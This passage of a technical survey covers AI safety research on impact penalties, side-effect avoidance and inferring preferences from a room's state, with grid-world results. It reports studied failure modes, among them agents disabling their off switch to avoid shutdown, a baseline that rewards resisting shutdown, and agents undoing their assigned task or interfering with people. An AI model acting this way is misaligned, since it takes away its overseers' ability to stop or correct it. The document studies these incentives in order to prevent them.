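Only the undiscounted, decreases-only version gives the agent no incentive to undo the rescue. The agent can still break the vase, and this version ignores how long that would take. No state has become unreachable, so the rescue incurs no penalty that the agent could reduce by reversing it. This works only because the version doesn't penalize reversible changes, so the agent would also receive no penalty for leaving a front door open.

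### What the stepwise baseline changes

The stepwise baseline compares each action with standing still for that one step, so the agent receives a penalty when it takes the vase off the belt. At the next step, the vase is off the belt in both the real world and the baseline. The agent receives no further penalty if it stands still, but a second one if it puts the vase back. With a penalty of 0.1 for each action, leaving the vase safely off the belt is worth 49.9 and putting it back is worth 49.8, so the agent leaves it there.

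Resetting the baseline at every step creates a new problem, because delayed effects can go unpenalized. Suppose the agent puts a safe vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later. Immediately after the action, the vase is intact in both the real world and the baseline. By the time it breaks, the vase is already at the end of the belt in both, so it breaks in the baseline too and the agent is never penalized.

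The remedy is an *inaction rollout*. After each action, the program simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing more, once starting from the actual state and once from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues replace each value $V_x$ with a weighted average over the simulated future:

$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big)$$

Here $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ is the state after $k$ steps of doing nothing. For example, let $V_x$ be 1 while the agent can still have an intact vase and 0 afterwards. In the rollout from the baseline, $V_x$ stays at 1 forever, so the average is 1. In the rollout from the actual state, it is 1 for two steps and then 0, so the average is $1 - \gamma^2$. The difference is $\gamma^2$, or about 0.98 if $\gamma = 0.99$. Comparing only the states right after the action would have given a difference of 0.

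Turner and colleagues found the same gap in an example where the agent will be shut down unless it disables an off switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on. Without a rollout, the program compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step and then doing whatever is best for staying on, which is to disable the switch a step later. With $\gamma = 0.996$, the values are 250 and 249, so the agent is penalized for a difference of 1. If the agent stays idle in both rollouts, the program compares an active agent with one that is off, and the difference is 250. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at one future moment, which is simple to compute but misses anything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues use a weighted average that includes all later steps.

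Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline discourages offsetting only when it is done by later actions. If a single button started a machine that took the vase off the belt and then put it back, the rollout after pressing the button would end with a broken vase, just like the baseline, so the agent could collect its reward with very little penalty.

The stepwise baseline also inherits a problem that arises when doing nothing would cause harm, as when an AI is driving a car and would crash if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that spilling coffee in the car makes no difference compared with a crash, so the agent isn't penalised for the spill.

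### Sushi, Vase and Box

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and deviation measures in small grid worlds. Their agent used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of the total future reward for every action in every state and corrects them as the agent learns. It trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. It used a perfect simulator to determine what would have happened if it had done nothing. The results are averages over 20 random seeds, with 1 for the best possible behavior and 0 for the bad behavior that the environment was designed to reveal.

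For each combination, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes. They measured performance with a score based on what the designer really wanted, which the agent never saw. A designer who could compute that score in practice could use it as the reward. A good result therefore shows that at least one of the eight weights works, but not that anyone could find it without the hidden score. A bad result is stronger evidence, because even the best of the eight weights failed. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on attainable utility, limits the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes by adjusting the weight while the agent is running.

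The Sushi environment tests for interference. A dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person who will eat it. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, since it had no reason to avoid the dish and sometimes walked into it. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0. The agent knocked the dish off the belt because the starting state would have been harder to restore once the person had eaten the sushi. Scores were close to 1 with both the initial and stepwise inaction baselines, because the person eats the sushi in those baselines too.

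In the Box environment, the agent has to push a box out of the way to reach its goal. The shortest route pushes the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer one pushes it sideways, where the agent can still move it. The agent gets 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. After either push, the agent is on the other side of the box and cannot restore the starting position. Unreachability is therefore 1 for both routes, and the agent took the short one under every baseline, as it did without a penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1, because a box in a corner rules out far more states than one pushed sideways.

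In the Vase environment, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. It had nothing to gain by putting the vase back, so the penalty caused the offsetting. The table gives the outcomes for all three environments.

| Baseline | Deviation measure | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Good | Good | Box in corner |
| Starting state | Relative reachability | Takes sushi | Good | Good |
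| Starting state | Attainable utility | Takes sushi | Good | Good |
| Initial inaction | Unreachability | Good | Puts vase back if discounted | Box in corner |
| Initial inaction | Relative reachability | Good | Puts vase back, unless undiscounted and decreases only | Good |
| Initial inaction | Attainable utility | Good | Puts vase back; mixed if decreases only | Good |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Good | Good | Box in corner |
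| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | Good | Good | Good |
| Stepwise inaction | Attainable utility | Good | Good | Good |

Some of the good results have uninteresting explanations. Unreachability with the starting-state baseline passed the Sushi test only because the agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always 1 and did not affect its choices. The starting-state baseline passed the Vase test because the vase is intact at the start. Krakovna and colleagues attributed the mixed result for attainable utility to convergence problems, meaning the learned values had probably not settled. They left out its undiscounted version for the same reason.

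Three combinations did well in every test environment: relative reachability with the stepwise baseline, attainable utility with the stepwise baseline, and undiscounted, decreases-only relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues concluded that a penalty needs the stepwise baseline if it is meant to cover reversible as well as irreversible changes.

### No offsetting as a requirement

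Turner and colleagues explicitly ruled out offsetting in their list of properties for a well-behaved agent. The agent must have no incentive to reduce its measured penalty artificially. They give the example of a factory robot that builds a car and immediately takes it apart.

They tested this in Offset, a version of the conveyor-belt world, and in four other grid worlds. In Options, the agent could wedge a crate in a corner. In Damage, it could bump into a person walking back and forth. In Correction, it could disable its off switch, and in Interference, it could stop a pallet on its way to someone. The agent earned 1 point for completing the task and lost 2 points from its hidden score if it caused the side effect.

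The full version of attainable utility, with stepwise baseline, absolute changes and rollouts, passed all five tests. Other versions each changed one of these choices. The version with the initial inaction baseline failed only Offset, the version that counted only decreases failed only Correction, and the version with the starting-state baseline failed both Correction and Interference. A version that learned without a model of the world, and so could not compute rollouts, failed Correction.

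Turner and colleagues tested relative reachability with discounting, an initial-inaction baseline and a penalty only for decreases in reachability, and it failed Correction and Offset. They expected it to pass every test when combined with their other design choices, so these failures were not evidence that attainable utility is the better measure of deviation. Krakovna and colleagues found that every penalty with the starting-state baseline kept the agent from disabling the off switch, but the starting-state agent in *Conservative Agency* did disable it unless the penalty was so heavy that the agent gave up on its task.

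Penalizing absolute changes stops the agent from disabling the off switch, but with the initial inaction baseline it also penalizes the agent for every step in which the rescued vase survives. Penalizing only decreases, without discounting, leaves the vase safe but lets the agent disable the switch. The stepwise baseline was attractive partly because it let a designer penalize absolute changes without causing the agent to put the vase back.

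The random auxiliary goals worked surprisingly well. Turner and colleagues normally used 30, but five were enough to prevent side effects in Options. If an agent's ability to pursue one goal were unrelated to its ability to pursue another, it would probably take an enormous number of random goals before one happened to protect the crate. Turner and colleagues took the result as support for their idea that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together.

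### Larger tests in SafeLife

These grid worlds had at most dozens of states and one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a harder set of tests based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy adjacent cells. It earns points for building patterns in blue areas or removing red cells, plus one point for reaching the exit. Green patterns don't affect its score, but many are fragile, and a careless agent destroys them. SafeLife generates its levels automatically, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one layout.

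The side-effect score compares the pattern of green cells at the end of an episode with the pattern that would have developed without the agent. It uses the earth mover's distance, roughly the amount of movement needed to turn one pattern into the other, and a perfectly safe agent scores 0. Wainwright and Eckersley intended this score for testing only, because an agent trained on it would just learn to protect green cells.

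They first tried a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On quiet levels, a moderate weight was a reasonable compromise, though the agent still did a lot of damage. With heavier weights, it tended to do nothing. On levels with *spawners*, which keep producing new yellow cells at random, the penalty made the agent more destructive because it removed the new cells to bring the grid closer to its starting state. The same behavior occurred in the Sushi environment on a smaller scale.

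*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then applied attainable utility to four SafeLife tasks. SafeLife has billions of possible states, too many for the agent to learn values for 30 random goals over individual states. Instead, the agent explored at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress its observations into a single number, which became its only auxiliary reward. It spent a million steps learning to maximise this reward and 3.9 million more learning the actual task, with a penalty for changing how well it could pursue the auxiliary reward.

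They compared the result with the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), without a penalty:

| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Removing red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Building patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Building patterns, with spawners | 111% | 39% |

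In two of the tasks without spawners, penalizing differences from the starting state led to fewer side effects than penalizing changes in attainable utility, but the agent received less reward. In tasks with spawners, it wandered and usually received no reward. Turner and colleagues attribute the contrast to reversibility. An agent penalized for changes in attainable utility incurs little penalty for pushing a crate aside because it could push the crate back, whereas an agent penalized for differences from the starting state incurs the full penalty for every crate it moves.

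The agents were tested only on the levels they had trained on, usually eight at a time, and side effects tended to increase with more levels. But agents trained with the worst setting of attainable utility still did less damage than PPO agents at every number of levels. Raising the final penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at still higher weights it stopped moving. A single auxiliary goal worked well and four or eight worked worse, although extra goals had reduced side effects in the small grids. Turner and colleagues could not explain this difference.

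SafeLife provides little evidence about offsetting. An agent that undoes its own work in SafeLife loses the points it earned, so it has much less reason to cancel the task than the agent in the Vase environment, which keeps its 50 points. Also, an agent that broke a green pattern and rebuilt it exactly before the episode ended would score as well as one that had never touched it.

### The view in 2019

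The case against offsetting therefore came from the conveyor-belt vase and the dismantled car. Both examples involve task effects, so reversing them takes away what the principal wanted. Neither group had tested an instrumental effect, such as the open front door, so a penalty that discouraged all offsetting could pass all of their tests.

At the time, researchers saw this as an advantage. Wainwright and Eckersley listed the incentive to offset positive actions among the drawbacks of the initial inaction baseline. Krakovna later said on AXRP that when she wrote the paper, she considered the stepwise baseline clearly better because it avoided undesirable offsetting. In 2019, both her group and Turner's held that a well-designed penalty should give an agent no incentive to offset its own effects.

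## Reading preferences from the state of the world, 2019–2021

An impact penalty uses no information about what the principal likes, so it treats welcome and unwelcome changes alike. In 2019, Shah and colleagues proposed inferring the principal's preferences from their surroundings. People have usually lived in a house for years before a robot arrives, and the way they have left things is evidence of what they care about.

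Amodei and colleagues had used a similar premise to argue that an agent should change as little as possible. Shah and colleagues wanted the agent to work out which features of its surroundings people had brought about on purpose, so that it could protect those and be free to change the rest.

### The stated reward as evidence

The idea builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's behavior. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied the same reasoning to the reward function a designer writes down. A designer tests a reward in a training environment and keeps it if the robot behaves well there. The stated reward is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants in situations they considered, but poor evidence of what they want in others.

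Let $\tilde r$ be the stated reward, $r^*$ the true one and $\xi$ the path the robot takes in the training environment when it pursues $\tilde r$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\big(\kappa\, \mathbb{E}[r^*(\xi) \mid \tilde r]\big)$$

where $\kappa$ measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Suppose the designer tests a delivery robot on a map of dirt and grass. Whether the true reward for driving over lava is −10, 0 or +10, the robot takes the same path on this map, so the stated reward gives no evidence about lava. The robot then plans for the worst of the rewards it considers plausible, and drives around lava when it first meets some.

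In simulations, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also contained 5% lava. Robots that used this inference entered lava less often than robots that took the stated reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numerical readings for each square. All methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

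A robot that plans for the worst case would also avoid unexpected good things, such as a pot of gold. Planning this way can also reproduce an impact penalty. Suppose the robot counts its starting state as zero and allows the true weight on some feature to be anything from $-c$ to $c$. If it changes that feature by $x$, the worst case is $-c|x|$, which is a penalty for departing from the starting state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by comparing with the average features of the training environment. With either baseline, the robot has no evidence about the features the designer forgot.

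### Working backwards from what Alice left behind

Shah and colleagues look for that evidence in the state $s_0$ that the robot finds on arrival. They assume that the principal, Alice, has been acting there for $T$ steps, starting from an earlier state $s_{-T}$. Her reward is a weighted sum of features:

$$r(s; \theta) = \theta^\top f(s)$$

The list $f(s)$ contains features such as the number of broken vases, and $\theta$ contains a weight for each. A designer writes the list by hand, and the robot has to infer the weights.

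Alice is only roughly rational. She usually picks the better action when it is much better, and chooses almost at random when her options are about equally good:

$$\pi_t(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(Q_t(s, a; \theta)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q_t(s, a'; \theta)\big)}$$

Here $Q_t(s,a;\theta)$ is roughly the total reward she can expect after taking action $a$. Given two actions, she takes the better one about 52% of the time if its $Q_t$ is higher by 0.1, and about 95% of the time if it is higher by 3.

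With this model, the robot can calculate the probability of any particular past $\tau$, meaning a sequence of states and actions that ends in $s_0$:

$$p(\tau \mid \theta) = p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The robot saw none of this, so it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have produced what it sees now:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

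It then looks for the weights that make $s_0$ most probable, with a mild preference for small weights. It starts from a guess and improves it step by step, following the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

In effect, the robot compares what Alice must have done with what she would have done if its current guess about her preferences were right. Suppose it guesses that she likes broken vases. She would then have broken the vase, but the vase is intact in every past that fits the evidence, so the robot lowers the weight on broken vases. Shah and colleagues call the algorithm *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past* (RLSP).

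*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains the inference in terms of effort. Keeping a vase intact takes some care, so an intact vase is evidence that somebody wanted it intact. Dust gathers on a vase whatever Alice wants, so a dusty vase is not evidence that she likes dust. To tell these cases apart, the robot has to know how the world works. If it didn't know that dust settles by itself, it might conclude that Alice had put the dust there.

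### A vase and a carpet

A small example shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose a vase is still intact with probability 0.95 if Alice cares about it and 0.4 if she does not. A robot that starts with even odds and finds the vase intact should conclude

$$P(\text{cares} \mid \text{intact}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.70$$

Suppose the robot also finds a worn carpet, and the carpet would be worn with probability 0.6 whether or not Alice cares about it. The two probabilities cancel and the odds stay even, so the robot has learned nothing about whether she cares about the carpet.

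The longer the vase survives, the stronger the evidence becomes. If those figures describe one month, and the months are independent, the probability rises to 0.85 after two months and 0.97 after four. RLSP produces a single best estimate of the weights instead of probabilities like these. Shah and colleagues also tried a version that estimated the full distribution, but it was slower and noisier.

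### Adding the inferred reward to the stated one

The robot now has two rewards, the one Alice stated and the one it inferred. Shah and colleagues add them:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\, \theta_{\text{spec}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ contains the weights of the stated reward, and $\lambda$ multiplies that reward. Raising $\lambda$ therefore has a similar effect to lowering the weight β of an impact penalty.

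The two rewards tend to conflict. Alice gives the robot a task because she wants something to change, while the inferred reward usually favors the state she left. If her room is messy, the inferred reward gives the robot no reason to clean it, even if she has just asked it to. Shah and Krasheninnikov would have liked the robot to notice such conflicts and ask her, and they describe adding the two rewards as a simple heuristic. Shah and colleagues also tried using the stated reward as a starting guess for the inferred one. This worked about as well as adding them, though adding was perhaps slightly more robust.

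They tuned $\lambda$ for every method they compared, so a good result shows only that some value of $\lambda$ works. The same limitation applies to the penalty weights of Krakovna and colleagues.

### Four policies in six tests

Shah and colleagues built small grid worlds in which, except in one easy case, the stated reward leaves out something Alice cares about. They compared four policies. The first follows the stated reward alone. The second also loses reward for every feature that differs from its value when the robot arrived. The third uses undiscounted relative reachability with an inaction baseline. Relative reachability penalizes the agent for making states harder to reach. The fourth uses RLSP, and in these tests the robot knows the state $s_{-T}$ from which Alice started.

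| Test | Stated reward only | Penalty for changed features | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple collection | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty weight | Only with a small penalty weight | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
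| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the room with the vase, Alice asks the robot to go to a purple door, and the vase stands on the shortest path. The toy train test adds a train that runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The policy that penalizes changed features breaks the train immediately, so its position no longer changes. RLSP puts no weight on the train's position, because the train moves regardless of what Alice wants.

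In the apple test, the stated reward is zero. The robot finds two apples in a basket that used to be empty, infers that Alice wants apples there, and picks more. The two penalties give the robot no reason to act. But Shah and colleagues doubted that the ability to infer tasks is always desirable, because a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one Alice set.

RLSP's estimates also contained some mistakes. It gave small positive weights to standing on carpets in the vase room, because most routes to Alice's door cross one, and to carrying apples in the apple test. Alice did both only as a means to other goals. RLSP can therefore assign value to the means themselves, although this did no harm in these tests.

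### The batteries

The batteries test is the most similar to the rescued vase example, because the robot has to make a change that Alice wants but may not have mentioned. A toy train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. There were two batteries when Alice started and only one when the robot arrives, and nobody restocks them. Alice wants the train to keep running and the robot to be at the purple door. The stated reward includes both wishes in the easy version of the test, but only the door in the hard version.

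Both penalties count using up the battery as damage. In the easy version, the robot delivers the battery only if the penalty weight is small enough for the reward to outweigh the damage. In the hard version, the robot gets no reward for keeping the train running, so nothing offsets the penalty for using the battery. Relative reachability also doesn't penalize the robot when the train stops, because the train would have stopped in the inaction baseline too.

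RLSP succeeds in both versions. One battery is missing and the train is running, most likely because Alice put the battery in the train. The robot picks up the remaining battery, delivers it to the train when needed, and otherwise waits at the purple door.

RLSP succeeds here, but it infers both that Alice wants the train to run and that she dislikes having batteries, because the evidence barely distinguishes these two preferences. A robot that took the second inference literally would have a reason to empty a drawer of spare batteries. In this test both inferences lead to the same action, so the result can't show which one the robot is relying on.

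### The far-away vase

In the last test, the vase is in the robot's path but nowhere near Alice's route. Alice would hardly ever have broken this vase, even if she didn't care about it. The probability that it is intact might be 0.99 if she cares and 0.98 if she doesn't, so seeing it intact raises the probability that she cares from 0.5 to only 0.503. RLSP therefore gives broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walks through the vase. Both penalties protect the vase because they don't depend on what Alice has done.

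Shah and colleagues count this as a failure. In a later paper, some of the same researchers say that an algorithm should not learn anything in this case, since the vase gives so little evidence. Both descriptions are fair, because the robot draws the right conclusion from its evidence but then treats a lack of evidence as permission to break the vase. A small impact penalty for features the robot has learned nothing about might have saved the vase, though Shah and colleagues tested penalties and inference only as alternatives.

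The result also depends on the robot's information about Alice's past. When Shah and colleagues replaced her known starting point with a uniform distribution over all states, the robot avoided the vase, because Alice might have started at the purple door and her shortest route from there would have gone through the vase. The same change removed the mistaken preference for carpets. It also weakened some correct conclusions, such as the value of apples in baskets, because some apples might have been there before Alice began. The robot still behaved well in those tests.

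The robot also has to assume a length $T$ for Alice's past. If it assumes she has taken only one or two actions, it learns little, because those actions could have served many goals. If it assumes too long a past, it still learns what to avoid, but it is worse at inferring what to do, because someone who collected only two apples in 100 steps can't have wanted them much. In the batteries test, a long past would mean that Alice had waited until the 98th step to use a battery, which fits no reward very well.

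Some preferences leave no such evidence. People want the air to contain oxygen, but they didn't put it there, so RLSP would not infer that they want to keep it.

### Learning without hand-written features

RLSP sums over all possible pasts, which is feasible only in a tiny world. Lindner, Shah and colleagues replaced the full sum with samples in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021). Their algorithm, Deep RLSP, trains one neural network to predict Alice's last action from the present state and another to predict the state before that action. It alternates between the two networks to simulate a plausible past backwards. It then simulates forwards from the start of that past, choosing actions based on its current estimate of the reward, and adjusts the reward weights according to the difference in features between the two simulations.

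Deep RLSP also learns the features. A network called a variational autoencoder learns to describe each state by 30 numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of these. Lindner and colleagues trained this network separately, because a single observed state contains too little information to determine both the features and their weights. If the algorithm could infer any reward, it might infer one that gives a point for the exact state it observed and nothing for any other.

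They tested it on simulated robots with continuous movements. For each task, they trained an agent on the true reward, took a few snapshots of it in action and gave only those to Deep RLSP. They also tried a simpler method, which averages the features of the snapshots and rewards the agent for staying close to that average, without simulating the past. The scores are averages over three runs:

| Task | Agent trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP, 1 snapshot | Deep RLSP, 10 snapshots | Averaged features, 10 snapshots |
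|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 335 | 3 |
| Cheetah running forward | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,917 | 6,245 |
| Cheetah running backward | 13,361 | 5,730 | 7,917 | 12,829 |
| Hopper, penalized for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,998 | 3,103 |

Getting a third to a half of the full score from one snapshot is impressive when the alternative is to ask people. According to AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021), training the cheetah to run forward from human judgements takes 750 comparisons of video clips. But the results varied widely between runs, and the simpler method did as well or better on some tasks. The hopper also fell often, and when a fall ended the episode, its score with one snapshot dropped to 68, compared with 3,274 for the agent trained on the true reward.

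Simulating the past mattered more for less obvious skills. Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well from one snapshot of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, while the averaged features produced nothing similar. Jumping was harder to recover, and Deep RLSP needed 50 snapshots to match the original closely.

These experiments were about learning skills and provide little evidence about side effects. Lindner and colleagues also ran Deep RLSP on the earlier grid worlds with the hand-written features, and it behaved like the original RLSP. A door in those worlds is just a location, and nothing about its appearance would lead a network to single it out. The researchers removed the hand-written features only in tasks that had no side effects to avoid.

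In the grid worlds, the simpler method wrongly inferred that batteries should not be used up, because the observed state still contained a battery. It also gave no weight to broken vases, because the hand-written feature counted them and the count was zero. Lindner and colleagues thought the method would probably have protected the vase if the feature had counted unbroken vases.

Deep RLSP also worked only with short pasts. Errors in the backward simulation accumulated, and results were worse with 30 steps than with ten. Ten steps may be enough to explain how a cheetah got onto one leg, but a household's habits develop over months. Both algorithms assume that one person produced the state, but several people with different wishes usually share a house.

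### A common frame for different kinds of evidence

The stated reward and the state of a room are two of many things from which a robot can learn. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe them all in the same way. The person has chosen one option $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$, and each option corresponds to some behavior $\psi(c)$, usually the robot's. The person is more likely to choose options whose behavior has a higher reward:

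$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\kappa\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\kappa\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

To use a new kind of evidence, a designer has to specify the options the person had and the behavior each one stands for.

| What the person did | What they could have done | Behavior it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a reward function | Written a different one | What the robot does in training with that reward |
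| Left the house in a certain state | Left it in another state | The human pasts that end in that state |
| Gave an instruction | Said something else | The robot's paths that fit the words |
| Switched the robot off | Let it continue | Stopping there, or carrying on |
| Pushed the robot's arm aside | Pushed it differently | The original path, bent through the new position |

The alternatives matter because people leave things out when they speak. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

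If the pieces of evidence are independent, the robot can multiply their probabilities. Suppose the robot has found the vase intact, which makes the odds that Alice cares about it 0.95 to 0.4, or 2.375 to 1. The robot then walks towards the vase and Alice switches the robot off. If she would do this with probability 0.8 when she cares and 0.2 when she doesn't, the odds quadruple to 9.5 to 1, a probability of about 0.90.

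Jeon and colleagues point out that independence fails when the person can choose how to respond. If Alice could have nudged the robot onto a better path but switched it off instead, her choice is evidence that no small correction would have been enough. In a simulated example, a robot that took this into account ruled out more possible rewards than one that did not.

### What a closed door would show

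Neither Shah and colleagues nor Lindner and colleagues tested offsetting. None of their grid worlds has a door that the robot opens and could close behind it. Any claim about how the method would treat the front door is therefore an inference from the mathematics.

Suppose a robot arrives at a house whose residents go out every day, and finds the front door closed. Closing a door takes an extra action, so people who didn't care would often leave it open. Suppose the door would be closed with probability 0.98 if the residents want it closed and 0.2 if they don't care. A robot that initially thought both equally likely should now assign probability 0.83 to their wanting it closed. If a spring closes the door automatically, the two probabilities are equal and the robot learns nothing. It also learns little if nobody has used the door for a year, for the same reason as with the far-away vase.

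The inferred reward could then change what the robot does on its trip to the shop. In the earlier calculation, the trip was worth 0.81 if the robot left the door open and 0.73 if it took the time to close the door. The robot will close the door if the inferred preference adds more than about 0.08 to the value of the trip that includes closing it. The robot needs no rule about undoing its own effects, because the inferred reward is higher when the door is closed.

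The same reasoning could protect the rescued vase. If the house contains other vases that have survived for years among people who might have knocked them over, the robot should infer that the residents want vases intact. Putting the rescued vase back on the belt would then reduce the robot's reward. The robot could therefore reverse the other effect but leave the vase off the belt.

However, a closed door is weaker evidence than an intact vase. A single accident at any time would have left the vase broken, so its survival reflects the household's whole past, while the door reflects only what the last person did. A robot that found the door closed on two separate days could raise the probability from 0.83 to 0.96, provided the observations were independent.

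The inferred reward also depends only on the state of the door, not on who opened it. The robot would have the same reason to close a door that a resident had opened to let in air. Doing so goes beyond offsetting the robot's own side effects and can interfere with what the resident is doing.

The method could bring back the incentive to undo the task. A robot that finds most cups in the cupboard may infer that cups belong there. If it gets a single reward for making tea, it could collect that reward and then put the full cup away. The published tests could not reveal this problem because the robot earned the stated reward on every step it spent at the purple door, so leaving would have reduced its reward.

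One look at a house is not always enough to distinguish what people want from what they are using. RLSP assumes that Alice's plan ended when the robot arrived, so it treats everything in the room as a finished result. If she is halfway through painting the hall, the robot may infer that she likes having a ladder there. As future work, Shah and colleagues suggested splitting her reward into a part for her current task and a part for what she wants to keep unchanged, perhaps by comparing people who have different tasks but share the same background preferences.

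## Some undoing turns out to be wanted, 2020

Shah and colleagues had hoped to separate what Alice is currently doing from what she wants to keep as it is. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues found that impact penalties need a similar distinction. They had treated offsetting as a fault in 2018, but an example with a front door changed their view.

### The front door

Krakovna and colleagues describe the errand as a small Markov decision process. The agent starts in the house and has to reach the store. When it opens the door to leave, a vase inside the house is still intact. Wind will knock the vase over unless the agent closes the door behind it.

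They argue the case without numbers, but a few make it easier to follow. Suppose the agent gets 20 points for the trip, loses 10 if it breaks a vase, and loses 1 if it closes the door, because that takes time.

Under the stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts, the program runs two simulations when the agent opens the door. In one, the agent does nothing after opening the door, and the vase breaks. In the other, the agent stays in the house, and the vase survives. The agent loses 10 points for the difference. At the next step, the door is already open in both the real world and the baseline. If the agent leaves it open, the vase breaks in both simulations, and the agent loses nothing more. If it closes the door, it loses 1 point and doesn't get the 10 back.

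The initial inaction baseline compares the real world with one in which the agent never left the house. The vase is intact in that world, so the agent receives a penalty of 10 only if the vase breaks in the real one.

| Baseline | Agent leaves the door open | Agent closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction | 20 − 10 = 10 | 20 − 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Initial inaction | 20 − 10 = 10 | 20 − 1 = 19 |

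The agent therefore leaves the door open under the stepwise baseline and closes it under the initial inaction baseline. Removing the rollouts doesn't help, because the agent would then receive no penalty for the vase in either case and would still leave the door open to save a point.

The stepwise baseline can also directly penalize closing the door, as Krakovna pointed out on AXRP. If the deviation measure counts absolute changes, closing the door counts as a second impact because it changes the vase's future from broken to intact. The agent receives another penalty of 10 and ends with −1.

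A rule that returned the agent's 10 points when it closed the door would also give it a reason to put the vase back on the conveyor belt. The agent loses points for taking the vase off the belt, and the same rule would return them if it put the vase back.

### The red light

In the forum post she signed as Vika, Krakovna gives a second example. An agent has to drive along a straight road from A to B and earns a reward for reaching B. Once the agent accelerates, the car keeps moving at a constant speed if the agent does nothing. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light, so the agent has to stop and then accelerate again.

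With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives the penalty for the predicted collision when it first accelerates. At the light, hitting the pedestrian has become the default outcome, so driving on adds no penalty, while stopping would probably add another. The initial inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with a car still parked at A and a pedestrian who crosses safely, which gives the agent a reason to stop.

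Stopping offsets the earlier acceleration only temporarily, because the agent needs its speed again to reach B. In the door example, the agent no longer needs the open door once it is outside. An agent that can offset an instrumental effect therefore also has to work out when it no longer needs that effect.

The initial inaction baseline helps here because the agent itself set the car in motion. If it had taken over a car that was already moving, the car would hit the pedestrian in that baseline too. The agent would then receive no penalty for driving on, just as under the stepwise baseline.

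Adam Shimi, a commenter on the post, asked whether the agent could compare each possible next state with the present one. A death is a larger change from the present than a car slowing down, so such an agent would brake. He thought the door case was less clear. Turner replied that he liked this baseline and kept returning to it, but said it gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. The agent is running now and could stay running, so letting someone switch it off would count as a very large change. Turner also suggested training a simpler policy to represent what should normally happen and using it as the baseline instead of doing nothing.

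### A rule that no baseline follows

Under Krakovna's rule, an agent should offset instrumental effects, such as the open door and the car's speed, and leave task effects, such as the rescue of the vase. The rule also covers by-products that the agent never used. On AXRP, host Daniel Filan raised the case of an agent that sets up a nuclear power plant and should clean up the resulting pollution. Krakovna considered this equivalent to the door example.

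None of the three baselines follows this rule in general, because none of them takes the objective into account. The stepwise baseline includes every completed change from the next step on, so the agent has no reason to close the door or undo the rescue. The initial inaction baseline keeps counting both changes as side effects, which gives the agent a reason to undo the rescue as well as close the door. The starting-state baseline happens to give the right answer in both examples, since the world began with a closed door and an intact vase, but it brings back the incentive to interfere with other people.

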